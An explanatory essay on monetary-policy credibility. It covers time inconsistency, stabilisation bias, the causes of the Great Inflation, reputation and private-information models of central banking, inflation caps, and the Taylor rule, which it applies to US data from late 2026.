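Suppose that the shock is 3.3 per cent and lasts for one year, that people expect zero inflation from the third year on, so that π₂ = y₂, and that λ is again 0.5. The total loss is the sum of the losses in the first two years. Once the shock has gone, a bank with discretion has no reason to cause a recession in the second year, so it chooses zero inflation and a zero output gap. People know this, so πe₂ is zero, and in the first year the bank chooses the π₁ that minimises ½π₁² + ¼(π₁ − 3.3)², which is 1.1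 per cent. A bank that can commit chooses policy for both years at once. It minimises the total loss when π₁ + ½y₁ = 0 and π₁ + 1.5π₂ = 0, which gives inflation of 0.9 per cent in the first year and −0.6 per cent in the second.

| Situation | Inflation, year 1 | Output gap, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Output gap, year 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank promises tight policy and keeps the promise | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.49 |
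| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Bank has discretion and people foresee its choice | 1.1 | −2.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |

The losses have the same order as in the Barro–Gordon model. By the second year the promise has already had its effect, and keeping it would only cause a small recession that the bank would rather avoid. People expect the bank to break the promise, so it can't use the promise to fight the shock, and the first year has more inflation and a deeper recession. Economists call this the stabilisation bias. It does not raise average inflation, because a shock in the other direction produces the same errors with the opposite sign.

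The stabilisation bias may do a lot of harm. *Time-Inconsistent Monetary Policies* (Dennis, 2003) describes a study by Dennis and Ulf Söderström that compared discretion with commitment in a range of statistical models of the economy. Typically, the bias did as much harm as a permanent rise in inflation of 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Discretion made inflation more variable and output less variable in those models, whereas in the two-year example it makes both worse.

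So a central banker who agrees with Blinder can still gain from commitment. But the stabilisation bias cannot explain why inflation stayed high for a decade or more. Explaining that still requires assuming that the central bank wants extra output or has a special fear of recession.

### The Great Inflation

Inflation in the United States drifted upwards from the early 1960s to the early 1980s and then fell. Dennis puts the peaks at 10.5 per cent in 1975 and 9.6 per cent in 1981. Barro and Gordon thought their model could help explain the rise, because the natural rate of unemployment had also risen, which made surprise inflation more tempting for policymakers.

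Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*, tested this on quarterly American data from 1960 to 1997. In the model, inflation is a fixed multiple of the natural unemployment rate that the bank expects. Inflation and unemployment may therefore each drift far over the decades, but they should drift together, which statisticians call cointegration. Ireland rejected the hypothesis that the two series were not cointegrated, both for the whole period and for the years after 1970. Nonejad, in *Reproducing the results in "Does the time-consistency problem explain…"*, later obtained the same central results from the same data with a different statistical method.

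The model did much worse at explaining changes in inflation from one quarter to the next. Ireland tested its short-run restrictions with a statistic that should exceed 29.6 only once in a thousand times if the model is right. The statistic was 275 for the whole period and 196 for the years after 1970. The main reason is that when inflation departed from the level predicted from unemployment, it took a long time to return, while in the model it returns at once. Ireland thought it unreasonable to expect three simple equations to capture all the short-run movements, and was more impressed that they gave plausible, precise and stable estimates of quantities such as the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment.

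Ireland saw strong support for the model in the long-run results, but other theories also predict that inflation and unemployment will rise and fall together. Oil shocks can raise both. Both can also rise when the natural rate of unemployment goes up and officials, failing to notice, keep stimulating the economy to restore a rate that is no longer sustainable.

Ireland's explanation also fits poorly with evidence from abroad. Inflation in many rich OECD countries started low in the 1960s, peaked in the 1970s or early 1980s and then fell, which suggests a common cause. *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* applied Ireland's approach to these countries and found that it fitted the data only in the United States. Barro and Gordon also predicted that inflation rises when countries give up a gold standard or fixed exchange rates, which might help explain the pattern. Many countries gave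 up fixed rates in the early 1970s, but American inflation had already been rising for years.

Chappell and McGregor studied what officials said at the time, as detailed in the records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American monetary policy. They used the records from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. While reading them for another study, they kept a file of passages that seemed relevant to economists' debates. They acknowledge that this method is selective and cannot rigorously test one explanation against another.

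The passages match several of the model's premises. In February 1974 Governor Jeffrey Bucher doubted that Congress would accept unemployment of even 5 per cent, and was certain that it would not accept 6. Robert Gordon later estimated that the natural rate in the mid-1970s was 5.4 per cent, and later still put it at 6. Politicians therefore seem to have wanted unemployment below the natural rate, and the committee felt the pressure. Its members also treated expected inflation as fixed when they met. In 1978 Governor Charles Partee spoke of a "built-in inflation rate" resulting from labour contracts already signed. The committee also made its decisions one meeting at a time. When Frank Morris of the Boston Federal Reserve Bank complained in 1976 that its forecasts were too short to show how stimulus would affect prices, Burns agreed that longer-run aims were beneficial, but said that "we have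 to do something very specific today". Lawrence Roos of the St Louis bank compared the committee to an alcoholic who takes one more drink each time and always means to stop later.

J. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian, found no sign in the Federal Reserve's deliberations of the 1970s that time inconsistency had played any part. It could still have played one, since officials can be caught in the problem without having a name for it. But the deliberations would look much the same if the cause was not time inconsistency but short-sightedness, or giving in to politicians whose aims differed from the public's.

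DeLong and the economist John Taylor preferred the simpler explanation that policymakers had followed a mistaken theory, the original Phillips curve, which left out expectations. When the policy failed, economists changed their theory and inflation came down. Stokey also lists the inflation of the 1970s as a possible case of well-intentioned but misguided policy. This explanation has the advantage that economists in many countries learned the same lesson at about the same time. But some officials knew better quite early. Darryl Francis, Roos's predecessor at the St Louis bank, told the committee in May 1971 that unemployment had averaged about the same whether money grew by 6, 3.5 or 1.5 per cent a year. Chappell and McGregor note, however, that the St Louis bank's view differed distinctly from the committee's mainstream.

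Athanasios Orphanides argued that officials in the 1970s followed a sensible modern strategy but misjudged the natural rate of unemployment. Thomas Mayer similarly found that the committee kept predicting too little inflation and too much unemployment. Chappell and McGregor ask why the committee did not correct such mistakes sooner, when inflation was obvious, and point out that its members often knew they were risking more of it. Officials who see high inflation, though, may blame oil or wage demands before they doubt their own estimate of the natural rate.

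In the Barro–Gordon arithmetic, this error is hard to tell from time inconsistency. Suppose a bank does not want extra output but overestimates the sustainable level by 4 per cent. It will aim for output 4 per cent too high, just like the bank with k = 4, and if people come to expect what it does, inflation will again settle at 2 per cent with no gain in output. But a promise to keep output at its sustainable level would not help this bank, because it thinks it is already trying to do so.

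Oil prices probably explain less of the inflation than most people assume. Chappell and McGregor quote a 2003 speech in which Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that the large rises in oil prices could not have happened without earlier monetary expansion, and that they would have caused little inflation at home if the Federal Reserve had not accommodated them. But Dennis suggests that oil shocks raised unemployment and so gave policymakers more reason to try for surprise inflation.

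I think mistakes about the economy explain the start of the Great Inflation better than time inconsistency does, since they fit more countries and do not require officials to have wanted the impossible. Time inconsistency better explains why high inflation lasted. By the mid-1970s people expected it, and a central bank that lacked credibility could end it only by causing a recession. Peter Ireland argued that if ignorance caused the inflation, economists have already removed the cause. But if the Barro–Gordon model is right, he warned, inflation fell in the 1980s and 1990s largely because the natural rate of unemployment fell, and another run of bad luck could bring it back.

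## Reputation and private information

A central bank sets policy repeatedly, and people remember what it did last time. If they stop believing a bank that has deceived them, fear of losing their trust might make it keep its word without any law or contract.

### When losing trust is punishment enough

In the worked example, the bank's loss is 4 if it keeps a promise of zero inflation, 2.67 if it breaks one that people believed, and 6 if people expect 2 per cent and get it. Suppose that people believe the promise until the bank breaks it, then expect 2 per cent for one year, and then trust the bank again. Breaking the promise lowers the bank's loss by 4 − 2.67 = 1.33 this year and raises it by 6 − 4 = 2 next year. Let q be the bank's discount factor, the weight it gives to a loss next year relative to the same loss now. The bank keeps its promise if

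2q ≥ 1.33

so q must be at least 1.33/2, or about 0.67.

A period in the model is the time for which the bank can benefit from a surprise before people adjust. If that is a year, only a very impatient bank fails this test, since a discount factor of 0.67 means discounting the future at 50 per cent a year. If unions and employers sign three-year contracts, a bank fails once its discount rate exceeds about 14.5 per cent a year. The chance of leaving office can also make an official fail. If an official has a one-in-three chance of losing the job before next year and doesn't care what happens afterwards, a discount factor of 0.95 effectively falls to 0.63, and the official breaks the promise.

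A longer loss of trust deters cheating more. If people never believed the bank again, it would lose 2 every year, and a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough to deter it. A bank that cares more about output is also easier to deter, which is surprising because it gains more from cheating. Fischer noticed a similar paradox and explained that such a bank also loses more when trust is lost, since people then expect higher inflation. With a one-year loss of trust, the discount factor q must be at least 1/(1 + λ), which falls as λ, the weight on output, rises.

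### Why a promise of some inflation can be easier to keep

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, also assumed a one-period loss of trust but found that reputation could not sustain zero inflation. They used a different measure of the bank's cost:

z = ½aπ² − b(π − πe)

Here a measures the harm from inflation, and b measures the benefit from each percentage point of surprise inflation. The benefit is linear, so the fourth point of surprise is worth as much as the first, whereas in the worked example each additional point is worth less as output approaches the level the bank wants.

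Under this formula the bank's best inflation rate is b/a, whatever people expect. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that discretion again produces 2 per cent. The bank's loss is 0 if it promises zero inflation and keeps the promise, −2 if it breaks a promise that people believed, and 2 if people expect the 2 per cent it chooses. Breaking the promise therefore reduces the bank's loss by 2 this year and increases it by 2 next year, which is worth 2q today. If the bank discounts the future at all, the gain is larger than 2q, and people who know this do not believe the promise.

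They may still believe a promise of some inflation. For a promised rate π, the gain from breaking the promise is ½a(b/a − π)², and the discounted cost is ½aq[(b/a)² − π²]. The gain is no larger than the cost if

π ≥ (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

for promised rates up to b/a. With q at two-thirds, the lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is 0.4 per cent.

| Promised inflation | Gain from breaking the promise | Discounted cost of lost trust | Will the bank keep it? |
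|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.33 | No |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.28 | Just |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but it is no better than discretion |

Promising 0.4 per cent instead of zero removes over a third of the temptation to break the promise, because the bank is already part of the way to the rate it would choose. It hardly reduces the value of being trusted, because inflation of 0.4 per cent does little harm. A more patient bank can credibly promise less inflation, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the lowest credible rate is 0.05 per cent. Barro and Gordon expected governments to care less about the future during wars, which would raise the lowest credible rate.

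Zero inflation fails here because the punishment is short as well as because the benefit is linear. If people never again trusted a bank that broke its promise, any bank with a discount factor of at least 0.5 could keep a promise of zero inflation. Barro and Gordon saw that longer punishments always look better in their model, since people never have to carry them out, but they had no satisfactory way to say how long people would stay suspicious.

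Their argument also works only if there is no known final year. In a final year, the bank would have no reason to protect people's trust, so it would inflate. People would expect this no matter what the bank did the year before, so it would have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Central bankers do have limited terms, but Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, doubted that the end of a term is a true final year, because a policymaker who cares about society would consider how cheating affects people's trust in their successor.

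### Reputation as a belief about the policymaker

Reputation can survive a known final year if people are unsure what kind of policymaker they face. In *Inflation and Reputation* (1984; journal version 1985), Backus and Driffill applied an idea that the game theorists David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed to study competition between firms. A tough policymaker never inflates. A weak one is tempted to inflate but can hide this by acting like a tough one. People cannot see which type they have, so they judge from past inflation, and a single inflationary year reveals that a policymaker is weak.

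Backus and Driffill let the public act strategically, as a single large union might when bargaining over wages. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) instead assumes many separate people who simply forecast inflation as well as they can. Its tough policymaker has made a binding commitment to zero inflation, while its weak one shares the public's aims but cannot commit.

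Suppose that a policymaker serves for ten years, that people initially see a 10 per cent chance that the policymaker is tough, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. With a = 1 and b = 2 as before, Barro's equations give the following pattern, provided that inflation has been zero so far:

| Year | Belief that the policymaker is tough | Chance that a weak policymaker inflates this year | Expected inflation |
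|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 10% | 44% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 17% | 54% | 0.9 |
| 9 | 30% | 65% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 55% | 100% | 0.9 |

A small doubt about whether the policymaker is weak is therefore enough to keep a weak one from inflating for six years. Early on, the remaining years of low expected inflation are worth more to it than one surprise. Near the end they are not, and it starts to inflate with some probability. Its behaviour has to be unpredictable at that stage. If people were certain that a weak policymaker would inflate in year 8, zero inflation that year would prove that the policymaker was tough. People would then expect zero inflation in year 9, so a weak policymaker would do better to wait and surprise them then.

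From year 7 on, a tough policymaker delivers less inflation than people expect, which causes a recession. Backus and Driffill also concluded that trying to bring inflation down can cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible. Barro found it puzzling that expected inflation does not fall as the policymaker's reputation improves. This happens because a weak policymaker becomes more likely to inflate as the end approaches, which offsets people's growing belief that the policymaker is tough.

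Fischer found it hard to believe that a central bank would create inflation "because the dice fell one way rather than another". Rogoff showed that policymakers need not act at random. If they differ by degrees in how much they lose by breaking a commitment, each can have a definite date for inflating, which looks random to people who cannot see how much that policymaker would lose.

John Vickers raises a different objection that is harder to set aside. If a tough policymaker is simply someone who dislikes inflation more than most, they may prove it at the start by pushing inflation below zero and accepting a recession. A weak policymaker may find this too painful to copy and instead inflate immediately, so there is no long period in which the weak imitate the tough. *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* reconciles the two results and finds that uncertainty still produces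 low or zero inflation when the government's possible preferences are more varied.

In *Debt Inflation and Government Reputation* (2024), a prudent government with a poor reputation may also imitate an imprudent one, choosing similar inflation and deficits. Lower inflation would rebuild its reputation but also raise the real interest rate and, with it, the government's debt. A good policymaker who inherits distrust may therefore not find it worthwhile to regain trust.

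Professional economists' inflation forecasts offer some evidence that reputation matters. King and Lu infer from the Survey of Professional Forecasters that American policy lacked commitment before 1980 and had it afterwards, and that changes in reputation were central to the path of inflation. They use their own model to estimate reputation from the forecasts, so the finding depends on that model being roughly right.

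### Which promise will people believe?

A patient bank can often credibly promise many different inflation rates. Suppose that the bank in the worked example has a discount factor of 0.9 and promises 1 per cent inflation. Its loss is 4.5 if it keeps the promise and 4.17 if it breaks it, so breaking it gains 0.33. The discounted loss from a year without trust is 0.9 × (6 − 4.5) = 1.35, which is larger than the gain, so the bank keeps its promise. It would also keep a promise of zero, 0.5 or 1.5 per cent. The calculation does not explain why people would expect zero inflation rather than 1.5 per cent.

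*Sustainable Plans*, a 1990 paper by V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, states the problem in a general form. A plan is sustainable if, whatever has happened so far, the government wants to carry it out and people are making the best choices for themselves given what they expect. A plan passes this test if the government does at least as well by continuing it as by making the best single departure and then facing the worst sustainable outcome. In the tax example, the worst outcome is that households never store goods again, because they always expect the government to seize them. If the government is patient, a wide range of tax rates will pass, including some that serve its citizens poorly.

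Barro and Gordon dealt with this by letting the policymaker announce an inflation rate at the start and assuming that people accept it if it is enforceable. Rogoff was "extremely uncomfortable" with that reasoning, since governments have obvious reasons to make false announcements. These models also assume that people respond to a tiny breach exactly as they would to massive inflation, which he thought implausible. If expectations rose only gradually with the size of the breach, the models would probably have fewer possible outcomes, but some of the good ones might disappear too.

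The simplest form of Barro's model avoids the problem, because each initial belief leads to a single outcome. But economists then have to explain where the initial belief comes from. If people start out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that the bank is tough, they can rely on six years of zero inflation, but at 1 per cent they can rely on only two. A law or contract may therefore help even a patient bank, because it gives people a reason to expect one particular outcome. Rogoff concluded that it was too soon to treat reputation as a replacement for legal limits.

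### When people cannot see what the bank knows

In the examples so far, people could tell whether the bank had kept its promise. This is harder if the promise allows for changing circumstances. Barro and Gordon considered a bank for which surprise inflation is sometimes especially valuable, as in an emergency. Let b be 3 in an emergency and 1 in ordinary times, each equally likely, with a = 1. If commitment were possible, the best state-contingent rule would set inflation at 1 per cent in emergencies and −1 per cent in ordinary times, so people would expect zero on average. The rule causes a recession in ordinary times, which looks pointless when it happens, in order to keep expected inflation low enough for the bank to surprise people in an emergency. For such a rule to work through reputation, people must be able to check afterwards whether there really was an emergency.

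Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, studied what happens when the central bank has information that the public lacks. As Rogoff describes the model, the bank forecasts how much money people will want to hold and sets the money supply accordingly. If the forecast is wrong, inflation comes out higher or lower than the bank intended. The public sees inflation but not the forecast, so it cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate surprise that the bank blames on a mistake.

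Trust can still discipline the bank, but only with occasional periods of high inflation. People set a limit, and if inflation exceeds it, they expect high inflation for the next period, whatever the cause. With the right limit, the bank aims for zero inflation because aiming higher would make this punishment more likely. Honest mistakes still sometimes push inflation over the limit. If this happens in one ordinary year in ten, and each punishment is a year of 2 per cent inflation, then one year in eleven is a punishment year and average inflation is about 0.18 per cent. People know that the bank did not cheat, but they have to expect high inflation because otherwise it would cheat next time. Rogoff found this behaviour not particularly plausible, and it is hard to see how millions of separate people would settle on the right limit.

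One remedy is to choose a policy that people can observe more easily. Stokey discusses Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe's comparison of a money growth target with a fixed exchange rate. Anyone can see the exchange rate, so a central bank that fixes it is never punished for an honest mistake. A bank that can commit to a policy should choose whichever one makes inflation steadier, but a bank that can't commit may do better by fixing the exchange rate, even if foreign inflation makes its own inflation somewhat more variable.

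Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer argued that a central bank may prefer to keep the public unsure of its aims. Rogoff illustrates this with a bank for which surprise inflation is worth either nothing or 2 per point, with equal chances. Its best inflation rate is zero in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. If people know which case applies, they foresee inflation and the bank's average loss is 1. If they do not know, they expect 1 per cent in both cases, and the average loss is 0. Secrecy lets the bank create surprise inflation when it values it most. If Cukierman and Meltzer are right, the public's ignorance is partly the bank's own choice, and a law requiring disclosure could reduce it.

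### Discretion under a cap

If a central bank knows something useful that nobody else can check, a strict rule stops it from acting on that knowledge, while full discretion lets it use the knowledge as an excuse for inflation. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked what limits society should set on such a bank. They say a bank has discretion if its policy may vary with its private information. They found that the best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation, below which the bank may choose freely.

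Suppose, for example, that the best inflation rate for society is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 percentage points below a target to 3 points above it, and that only the bank knows the best rate. Once people have formed their expectations, the bank always wants inflation 1 point higher than is best for society. Asking the bank what it knows would not help, because it would exaggerate the need for inflation. With a cap 2 points above the target, the bank sets the rate it wants when the best rate is less than 1 point above the target, and otherwise sets inflation at the cap. When the cap binds, the best rate averages exactly 2 points above the target, so moving the cap up or down would do more harm than good.

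The next table changes the strength of the temptation. The losses are half the average squared distance from the best rate for society.

| Extra inflation the bank wants | Best cap, relative to target | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the cap | Loss with inflation fixed at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | +1 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| 3 points | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

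As the temptation grows, the best cap falls. When the temptation reaches 3 points, the bank wants to exceed the target whatever it knows, so it always sets inflation at the cap, which then works as a fixed rule. The same happens if the temptation stays at 2 points but the bank's knowledge matters less, so that the best rate is never more than 2 points from the target. Athey and colleagues conclude more generally that it is best to allow no discretion if the time inconsistency is severe and the private information is unimportant.

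The result assumes that society and the bank agree on what counts as a good outcome, that the bank controls inflation, and that people can see whether inflation has exceeded the cap. It also assumes that what the bank learns in one period does not help anyone predict what it will learn in the next. A technical condition rules out some unusual patterns of private information, but the equal chances in the example satisfy it. Under these assumptions, society gains nothing from more elaborate schemes, such as allowing high inflation this year in return for a tighter limit next year. If the bank's information stayed relevant for years, a scheme that took account of its past choices might do better.

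The cap also requires a commitment, because a government could otherwise raise the cap whenever it binds. Even an enforced cap leaves some inflation bias. In the example with a temptation of 1 point, average inflation is two-thirds of a point above the target, because the bank still adds its extra point whenever the cap does not bind.

How tight a cap should be therefore depends on how much central banks know that others do not. Kehoe said in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that without such knowledge, society could tell the Federal Reserve what to do. Stokey cites the economist Marvin Goodfriend's observation that a central bank's main advantage in forecasting is seeing data early. That advantage disappears once the data are public. A bank may also interpret the same data better than outsiders, but that would be harder to prove. If most of what matters is public, society can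 write much of the bank's response into a rule in advance, using figures that anyone can check.

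## The Taylor rule

The best-known rule built on public figures is a formula for the interest rate. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, gave it in this form, apart from the symbols:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the federal funds rate, which American banks charge each other for overnight loans and which the Federal Reserve steers. As before, y is the output gap and π is inflation, now measured over the past year. The real interest rate is an interest rate minus inflation, and r* is the real rate that keeps output at its sustainable level and inflation steady. Taylor set r* at 2 per cent, close to the economy's trend growth of 2.2 per cent.

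Setting the rate at r* + π would keep the real rate constant. The term 0.5(π − 2) raises the real rate by half a point for each point of inflation above a 2 per cent target, and 0.5y raises it by half a point for each per cent by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The first term lowers the real rate when inflation is below target, and the second lowers it when output is below its sustainable level. If r* is 2 per cent, the formula gives a rate of 4 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent and there is no output gap. With inflation at 4 per cent and an output gap of 1 per cent, it gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 per cent. Lowering r* to 0.5 per cent reduces that rate to 6 per cent.

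### Why the rate must rise by more than inflation

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. The rate rises by more than inflation because borrowers care about the real rate. A firm that borrows at 5 per cent while its selling prices rise by 4 per cent a year pays only about 1 per cent in real terms. The next table shows what happens when the central bank starts from an interest rate of 4 per cent and inflation rises from 2 to 4 per cent.

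| Rise in the interest rate per point of inflation | New interest rate | New real rate (previously 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 3 |

If a central bank raises its interest rate by only half a point when inflation rises by one point, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which adds to spending and pushes inflation higher. Economists call the requirement to raise the rate by more than one point the Taylor principle. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, cites two studies of model economies in which inflation is stable only if the central bank follows this principle.

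### A description that became a guide

Taylor drew on a project that compared interest-rate rules in nine economic models. Rules that responded to the exchange rate or the money supply generally did worse than rules that responded to prices and output. The appropriate size of the response differed across models, so Taylor chose round numbers and called the result "hypothetical but representative". The rule closely matched the federal funds rate from 1987 to 1992. The main exception came after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate to calm the markets.

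The match between the formula and the Federal Reserve's behavior is a little awkward for the case for rules, because officials had full discretion and had not even been shown the formula. Taylor wanted them to continue behaving this way deliberately, but not to follow the formula mechanically. He wrote that operating such a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". A quarter is too short to average out a jump in commodity prices, and too long to leave the interest rate unchanged at the start of a recession. But he also rejected pure discretion, and thought officials had to commit to a rule for at least several years to gain credibility.

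### The formula in late 2026

Taylor measured inflation with a price index for everything the economy produces. The Federal Reserve now defines its 2 per cent target by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which covers what households consume, so PCE inflation is the better measure for judging current policy. Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026) reports that it was 3.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, and 3.3 per cent without food and energy (the "core" rate). Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that the federal funds rate was then between 3.75 and 4 per cent.

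The table shows the rate the formula produces when the output gap is zero. The last column shows the output gap at which the formula would produce 3.875 per cent, the middle of the actual range.

| Inflation measure | r* | Formula's rate with no output gap | Output gap that would justify the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE, 3.8 per cent | 2 | 6.7 | −5.65 |
| Core PCE, 3.3 per cent | 2 | 5.95 | −4.15 |
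| PCE, 3.8 per cent | 0.5 | 5.2 | −2.65 |
| Core PCE, 3.3 per cent | 0.5 | 4.45 | −1.15 |

With Taylor's own r*, the actual rate was 2 to 3 points too low under the rule unless output was far below its sustainable level. Such a large shortfall in output is hard to believe when the economy had just grown at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, although an economy can grow fast from a low starting point. With core inflation and a low r*, the actual rate differed from the rule's rate by about half a point. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point on 9 December.

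### Numbers that nobody can observe

Statisticians can measure inflation, but nobody can measure r*. Economists infer it from how the economy behaves, and many of them lowered their estimates after the financial crisis of 2008. A mistake about r* does lasting damage. Once inflation settles down, the real rate has to equal the true r*, whatever the bank believes. Suppose that the true figure is 2 and the bank uses 0.5. Inflation then settles at the point where

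0.5 + π + 0.5(π − 2) = 2 + π

which is 5 per cent instead of 2.

Mismeasuring the output gap causes similar trouble. If a bank measures the gap from a level of output that is 4 per cent too high, by mistake or because it wants the extra output, it enters a gap of −4 when the true gap is zero. By the same arithmetic, inflation then settles at 6 per cent. So the formula removes the inflation bias only if the bank measures the gap honestly and roughly correctly.

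Orphanides applied the formula to the estimates that Federal Reserve staff had made at the time, from 1987 to 1992. The results differed from those based on 1994 data by a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and at worst by nearly 2 points. Much of the difference came from the output gap, which averaged −1.25 per cent in the staff's estimates and −0.23 per cent in the later data. Predicting no change in the federal funds rate from one quarter to the next would have been more accurate than applying the formula to the staff's figures. Waiting a few months for revised data does not solve the problem, because the figures for a given quarter were still changing a year later.

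Revised data can also mislead historians. In 1992 the federal funds rate was below the Taylor rule's rate as economists later calculated it, and some observers explained the gap by saying that the Federal Reserve was helping an economy held back by "financial headwinds". But the recovery looked weaker in the figures officials had at the time, and the federal funds rate was above the rule's rate calculated from those figures all year. Orphanides (2001) concluded more generally that estimates from revised data give a misleading picture of past policy.

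The same problem affects one explanation of the Great Inflation, that the Federal Reserve broke the Taylor principle in the 1970s by responding too weakly to expected inflation. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, used the information available to officials from 1966 to 1995 and found that the Fed responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after 1979. That fits the view that officials went wrong by misjudging the natural rate of unemployment.

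### Too many versions, and a floor at zero

An economist applying the rule has to choose an inflation measure, a value for r*, an estimate of the gap, and whether to use past or expected inflation. In September 2026 Chinn (2026), in *Where Should We Be, Taylor Rule Wise?*, used the default settings of the Atlanta Federal Reserve Bank's online calculator and got rates from 5.32 to 6.54 per cent, when the actual rate was 3.88. A day earlier Brooks (2026), in *Is the Fed Behind the Curve?*, had applied the rule to the Federal Reserve's own forecasts and concluded that its rate was not far too low. Forecasts can easily make that much difference. If a bank expects inflation to fall from 3.8 to 2.5 per cent, and there is no output gap, the formula's rate drops from 6.7 to 4.75. Forecasts are useful because interest rates take months to affect prices, but a bank that uses its own forecasts has much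 influence over the rate the formula gives.

In a deep recession the formula may give a rate that no central bank can set. With inflation at 1 per cent and output 7 per cent below its sustainable level, it gives −1 per cent. Rates cannot fall far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero from late 2008 to the end of 2015 and turned to buying long-term bonds and making statements about future rates, neither of which the formula covers. Yellen (2015), then chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote to the leaders of the House of Representatives that nobody had yet devised a simple rule that dealt adequately with this limit.

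### Rules for the instrument and rules for the target

Some economists object to any rule that sets the interest rate directly. Lars Svensson made this case in his 2003 article "What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?". The Taylor rule is an instrument rule, which ties the central bank's interest rate to a few published numbers. Svensson preferred a targeting rule, which states a condition that the bank's forecasts of inflation and output must meet and leaves the bank to find an interest rate that meets it.

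The example of the stabilisation bias contained a targeting rule, π + ½y = 0. If π stands for inflation above target, the central bank must accept output 2 per cent below its sustainable level for each percentage point of excess inflation. The rule doesn't specify an interest rate, so the central bank can use any information it has to choose one. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas closed three investment funds, an early sign of the financial crisis. Kocherlakota (2017), in *Rules versus Discretion*, uses this as an example of news that nobody could have written into a rule beforehand. The Taylor formula would have given the same rate the day after as the day before, since neither inflation nor output had moved yet. A central bank with a targeting rule could have lowered its forecasts and cut its rate at once.

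This flexibility makes a targeting rule harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with a calculator can apply the Taylor rule, but only the bank knows whether its forecasts are sincere. Simons had a similar complaint about his own price-index rule. A targeting rule can also leave out something important. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, said in 2015 that the Fed already had a rule, which was to aim for 2 per cent inflation and the natural rate of unemployment, with equal weight on each. Kocherlakota points out that this description includes no deadline, so it fits a plan to reach the goals in twenty years as well as it fits a plan to reach them in one.

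### Does following the rule work better?

The most disputed evidence comes from 2003 to 2005. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to 1 per cent in mid-2003, held it there for a year and then raised it slowly, while Taylor's formula gave a much higher rate. In 2007 Taylor argued that this cheap credit had contributed to the housing boom, whose collapse led to the financial crisis.

Bernanke replied in a speech in January 2010. He said the formula's rate was close to the actual one if it was calculated with the inflation forecasts officials had at the time. He also said that low interest rates were only weakly linked to rising house prices across countries, and he put more of the blame on careless mortgage lending. The point about forecasts is a reasonable defence of the officials, but it doesn't show that the low rate was harmless, since home buyers respond to the rate, not to the forecasts behind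 it. The cross-country comparison is more damaging to Taylor's claim because it gives reason to doubt that a higher rate would have prevented much of the boom.

Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, used data available at the time to measure how far interest rates in nine countries were from those that several rules would have given. Economies were more stable in periods when policy was closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was more stable. Using real-time data avoids Orphanides' objection to earlier work, but it is still uncertain whether following a rule caused the stability. In quiet years a simple formula works well and officials have little reason to depart from it, whereas a crisis brings both instability and departures. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland (2019), who favour rules, acknowledge that people often defend departures as responses to special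 risks, and that economists disagree about which periods were rule-based. Yellen wrote that even in the calm 1980s and 1990s the actual rate often differed substantially from the rule's, and that policy was tighter than the rule required for much of the time.

### Bills to make the Federal Reserve publish a rule

In the 2010s Republicans in Congress tried to give the rule some legal force. After a first bill in 2014, the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act on 19 November 2015. It would have required the Federal Reserve to describe its strategy or rule for adjusting interest rates and to explain how its choices compared with a reference rule like Taylor's. *Statement on Policy Rules Legislation* (2016) supported this part of the bill, arguing that a rule reduces uncertainty by giving the public information about future policy. Taylor signed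 the statement, as did Edward Prescott and two other Nobel laureates.

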